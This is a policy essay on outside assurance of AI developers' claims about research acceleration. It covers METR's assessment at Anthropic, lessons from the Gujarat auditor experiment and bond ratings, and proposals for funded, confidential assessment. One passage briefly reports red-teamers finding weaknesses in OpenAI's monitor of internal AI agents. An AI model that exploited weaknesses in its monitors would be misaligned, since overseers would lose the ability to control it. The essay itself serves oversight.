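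An accountant can't call a conclusion such as an acceleration of 1.9 "fairly stated" when including other developers' models gives 1.4 and there is no rule for choosing between them. METR's own team did not agree unanimously on the result. In such a case, an assurer should give its own estimate, as METR did, and explain why others might differ.

If an accounting firm attested only to the data behind a company's acceleration figure, the company could exploit this by announcing that the figure had outside assurance, and many readers would think the firm agreed with it. Adjusted profits disclosed in audited notes under IFRS 18 carry a similar risk. The assurer's report should therefore begin by stating what the assurer did not examine.

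Rules for other kinds of information have started with the lower level of assurance, with a higher level to follow. California's 2023 law on companies' greenhouse gas emissions provides for limited assurance at first and reasonable assurance from 2030. The EU planned the same progression for sustainability reports but abandoned the second stage to save companies money. Limited assurance for AI figures would probably last too, even if it were proposed as a temporary step.

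### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to get outside auditors to report honestly comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Factories there with a high potential to pollute must hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Working with the regulator, they took 473 factories and randomly chose about half for a new system that lasted two years. At those factories:

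- the researchers assigned the auditor at random, so the factory had no choice
- auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund
- independent engineers returned to a random sample of factories and repeated the measurements
- in the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke, when 59% actually did. False readings clustered just under the limit, which suggests that many auditors were making them up.

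Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Factories also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest sites. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported honestly under the new rules but kept misreporting under the old ones, so the incentives mattered more than the auditors' character. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015.

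The researchers changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much each change contributed. This matters for AI because some of the changes would be much easier to copy there than others.

METR already meets one condition, since Anthropic does not pay it. But Anthropic chose METR and could decline to invite it back. Nobody repeated METR's analysis, and the redactions prevent outsiders from doing so. A second team with the same access could recheck the scores and calculations, but it could not check the conclusion the way the engineers checked a chimney, because no instrument measures the true acceleration. Paying assessors for accuracy would therefore be a mistake, because it would reward them for agreeing with whoever did the recheck.

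In Gujarat, readings clustered just below the limit across hundreds of factories. Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" may look similar, but a single figure slightly under a threshold doesn't prove misreporting, since an honest figure can fall there too.

### When the company under review pays

The history of bond ratings allows a comparison, though not a randomised one, between raters paid by issuers and raters paid by investors. Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970, while its rival S&P kept charging investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, 2012) compared 797 bonds that both agencies rated between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average than S&P's. Once S&P charged issuers too, its ratings rose to match, mainly for bonds where it had more to gain from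 pleasing the issuer.

Competition between assessors can make this worse. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett et al., 2013) examined about 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars, and garages that failed a car risked losing its owner as a customer. If AI companies choose their own assessors, having more assessors to choose from may therefore lead to more lenient assessments.

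The evidence is mixed. In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam (2002) found no sign that accounting firms earning large consulting fees from a struggling client were less willing to warn that it might fail. They thought fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation kept the auditors honest. AI assessors have so far faced little risk of lawsuits, and their reputations are hard to test when readers can't see the evidence.

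Inspecting the auditors seems to help too. After the Enron scandal, Congress created a public board to inspect the work of firms that audit listed companies, but some foreign governments refused to let its inspectors in. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, found that auditors the board could inspect warned more often that clients might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. The countries that kept inspectors out may have differed in other ways, but his result fits the one from Gujarat.

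An assessor that refuses payment can still face other pressures. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says METR accepts no compensation for this work, though companies provide access and free use of their models. METR is funded by donations instead, and its *Updates* reports that it raised around $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, partly to track AI that improves itself. An organisation whose donors worry about AI might have a reason to find something worrying. In this case, METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, which counts against that suspicion.

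### What the companies have agreed to

On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and said that METR would publish its results. Anthropic asks evaluators to have expertise in testing advanced models and to be independent, which includes holding no equity in the company. The stated aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of an AI company's systems and the company's own. Six METR employees received equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), while the company kept the authority to require some redactions.

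Anthropic also named SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and said it was in early talks with others, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Accenture is a harder case for the independence test because it has had a partnership with Anthropic since late 2025 to bring Claude to its clients. The income from that partnership may be small for a firm of Accenture's size, but American law bars financial auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, so that nobody has to judge whether the income is small enough to ignore.

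The policy is voluntary, and Anthropic has been selective about which outsiders it gives access. A month earlier, it had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026).

OpenAI has also given outsiders access, but to test a safeguard rather than to measure how fast its research was moving. One person from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected systems in use, but METR had not verified the fixes, according to Bot Mutiny.

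Google took part in METR's pilot early in the year, when METR collected information from all four companies on trends in the pace of progress. METR lists an assessment of acceleration at Anthropic, but none like it at Google or OpenAI. There is therefore no METR estimate to compare with Google's statement in October that it saw no significant speed-up. Anthropic received far more scrutiny because it let assessors in, which Google and OpenAI did not.

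The law does little to reduce this imbalance. California's vetoed 2024 bill would have required annual independent audits, but SB 53 does not. Signatories of the EU's code of practice, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, are expected to bring in external evaluators for their most capable models unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator. Those evaluators test the models but don't check the company's claims about its research.

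### Proposals for frontier AI auditing

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, wants to turn such arrangements into a profession. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors with deep access to confidential information should verify developers' safety and security claims and compare the developers' practices with agreed standards.

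Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems that relies a good deal on what the company provides. Higher levels give the auditor more access, cover more of the company and last longer. At the highest level, the auditor should be able to detect deliberate deception. They recommend the lowest level for advanced AI developers in general and the second level as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

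These levels specify how far the auditor has to trust the company, which accountants' levels partly take for granted. A financial auditor can confirm a balance with a client's bank, but METR had no such independent source for Anthropic's unreleased models. It worked from Anthropic's records and staff, so its estimate would be wrong if those records were wrong. There is no evidence that they were, and hundreds of employees could notice if so. Still, an assurer could reduce the risk with little effort by running a few of the tests itself on the models that matter most.

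Cotra objects that auditing is premature until claims are standardised. This is a strong argument against asking auditors to attest to a conclusion, but a weaker one against asking them to check data, calculations and consistency when the company has already made a specific claim, such as "not yet by a factor of 2". Waiting for standards could also delay them, since auditors often learn what a standard needs to specify by trying to apply it.

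### A subpoena, or access in confidence

Kelsey Piper, a journalist at the magazine The Argument, proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz endorses the idea. Unlike an invitation, a subpoena can't be declined. Congress could ask for the forecasts behind the November 10 announcement and the evidence missing from METR's report, and lying to a committee is a crime.

A congressional subpoena is a poor tool for routine checking, though. The majority party decides whether to issue one, and a company that resists can delay it in court for months. Members of Congress have constitutional protection for what they disclose in official proceedings, so Anthropic couldn't be sure its secrets would stay confidential. Singling out Anthropic would also punish the company that gave METR access. If Congress uses subpoenas, it should send the same request to Google and OpenAI.

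The British committee is trying a gentler approach. Its chair, Liam Byrne, replied to Anthropic on the day the company refused. Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepts that there is a case for not publishing sensitive material but argues that it could still be shown to the committee in confidence. He asked for the unredacted report by December 11.

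This request is harder to refuse on the grounds Anthropic has given. Anthropic says it worries that other developers would learn from the material, and a parliamentary committee is not a developer. The company could reply that every additional reader makes a leak more likely. It might also doubt that members of parliament could interpret evidence that METR's specialists found ambiguous. The committee has limited power to compel disclosure, since Parliament no longer punishes people who ignore its summonses and the documents are in California.

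A technical agency with a legal right of access would be a better permanent holder of the full evidence. Bank supervision works this way in the United States, where government examiners have permanent offices inside the largest banks and must keep what they learn confidential. The agency could check whether redactions were justified and publish its verdict without revealing the secrets. Supervision would not eliminate misreporting. The banks that Begley and colleagues studied were all supervised, and they still underestimated their risks when capital was short.

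A public body and an independent assessor would also do different jobs, since a government can compel a company to cooperate and an assessor can publish an estimate that the government might find inconvenient. If the assessor kept the right to give the public body its unredacted report, it would not have to choose between losing its access and accepting the company's redactions as final.

### Money and people

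Assurance on this scale would be cheap for the companies. If each full-time assessor costs $500,000 a year, including salary and overheads, the 28 person-weeks that METR spent at Anthropic would cost about $270,000. Anthropic took in that much roughly every two minutes in the third quarter. The time senior researchers spend answering questions is probably a larger burden.

Regulators could therefore pay assessors from a common fund, as Gujarat did. A levy of 0.01% on Anthropic's revenue for the first three quarters of 2026 would have raised about $3.3 million, enough for a dozen assessments of that size. A public body would choose the assessor, and the company could object only to a conflict of interest or a security risk.

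Qualified assessors are scarcer than the money to pay them. If five developers each had two such assessments a year, the work would occupy only about six people full-time. But those people would need to understand how leading laboratories train their models, and the laboratories want to hire them too, as in the case of the job offer to METR's team member. Under American law, if a company hires a member of its outside audit team as a top finance executive, it must wait a year before the same firm can audit it again. A similar rule for AI assessors would protect their independence but might discourage some good candidates from taking the job.

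Splitting the work between accounting firms and specialists would help. Accounting firms have plenty of staff who can trace a score to a log or compare two documents, so the few specialists could spend their time on attribution and forecasts.

### Security and speed

An assessor who works with several laboratories holds secrets from all of them, which makes it a target for attackers. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had accidentally exposed. METR (2026) believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident, but it considered both near misses and increased its spending on security.

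Keeping the evidence on the company's own computers, as Anthropic does with METR's embedded staff, lowers the risk of a leak. But it may also let the company see which files the assessors open and what interests them. An agreement could forbid the company from looking at records of what the assessors open except to investigate a breach.

Speed may be the hardest requirement to meet. METR published its assessment only a week after its access ended, but its review of the August risk report came out on November 5 and assessed the situation as of July 15. In those 16 weeks, a company moving at twice its old pace would make as much progress as it used to make in 32.

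Financial reporting deals with delay by varying how thoroughly figures are checked. An AI company could publish its own figure at once and label it unchecked, get limited assurance on the data and consistency every quarter, and have a team like METR's examine the conclusion once or twice a year. Assessors already inside the company might finish the quarterly check in days. They would also be there when the company made a forecast, so they could record it before anyone knew how the next model would turn out.
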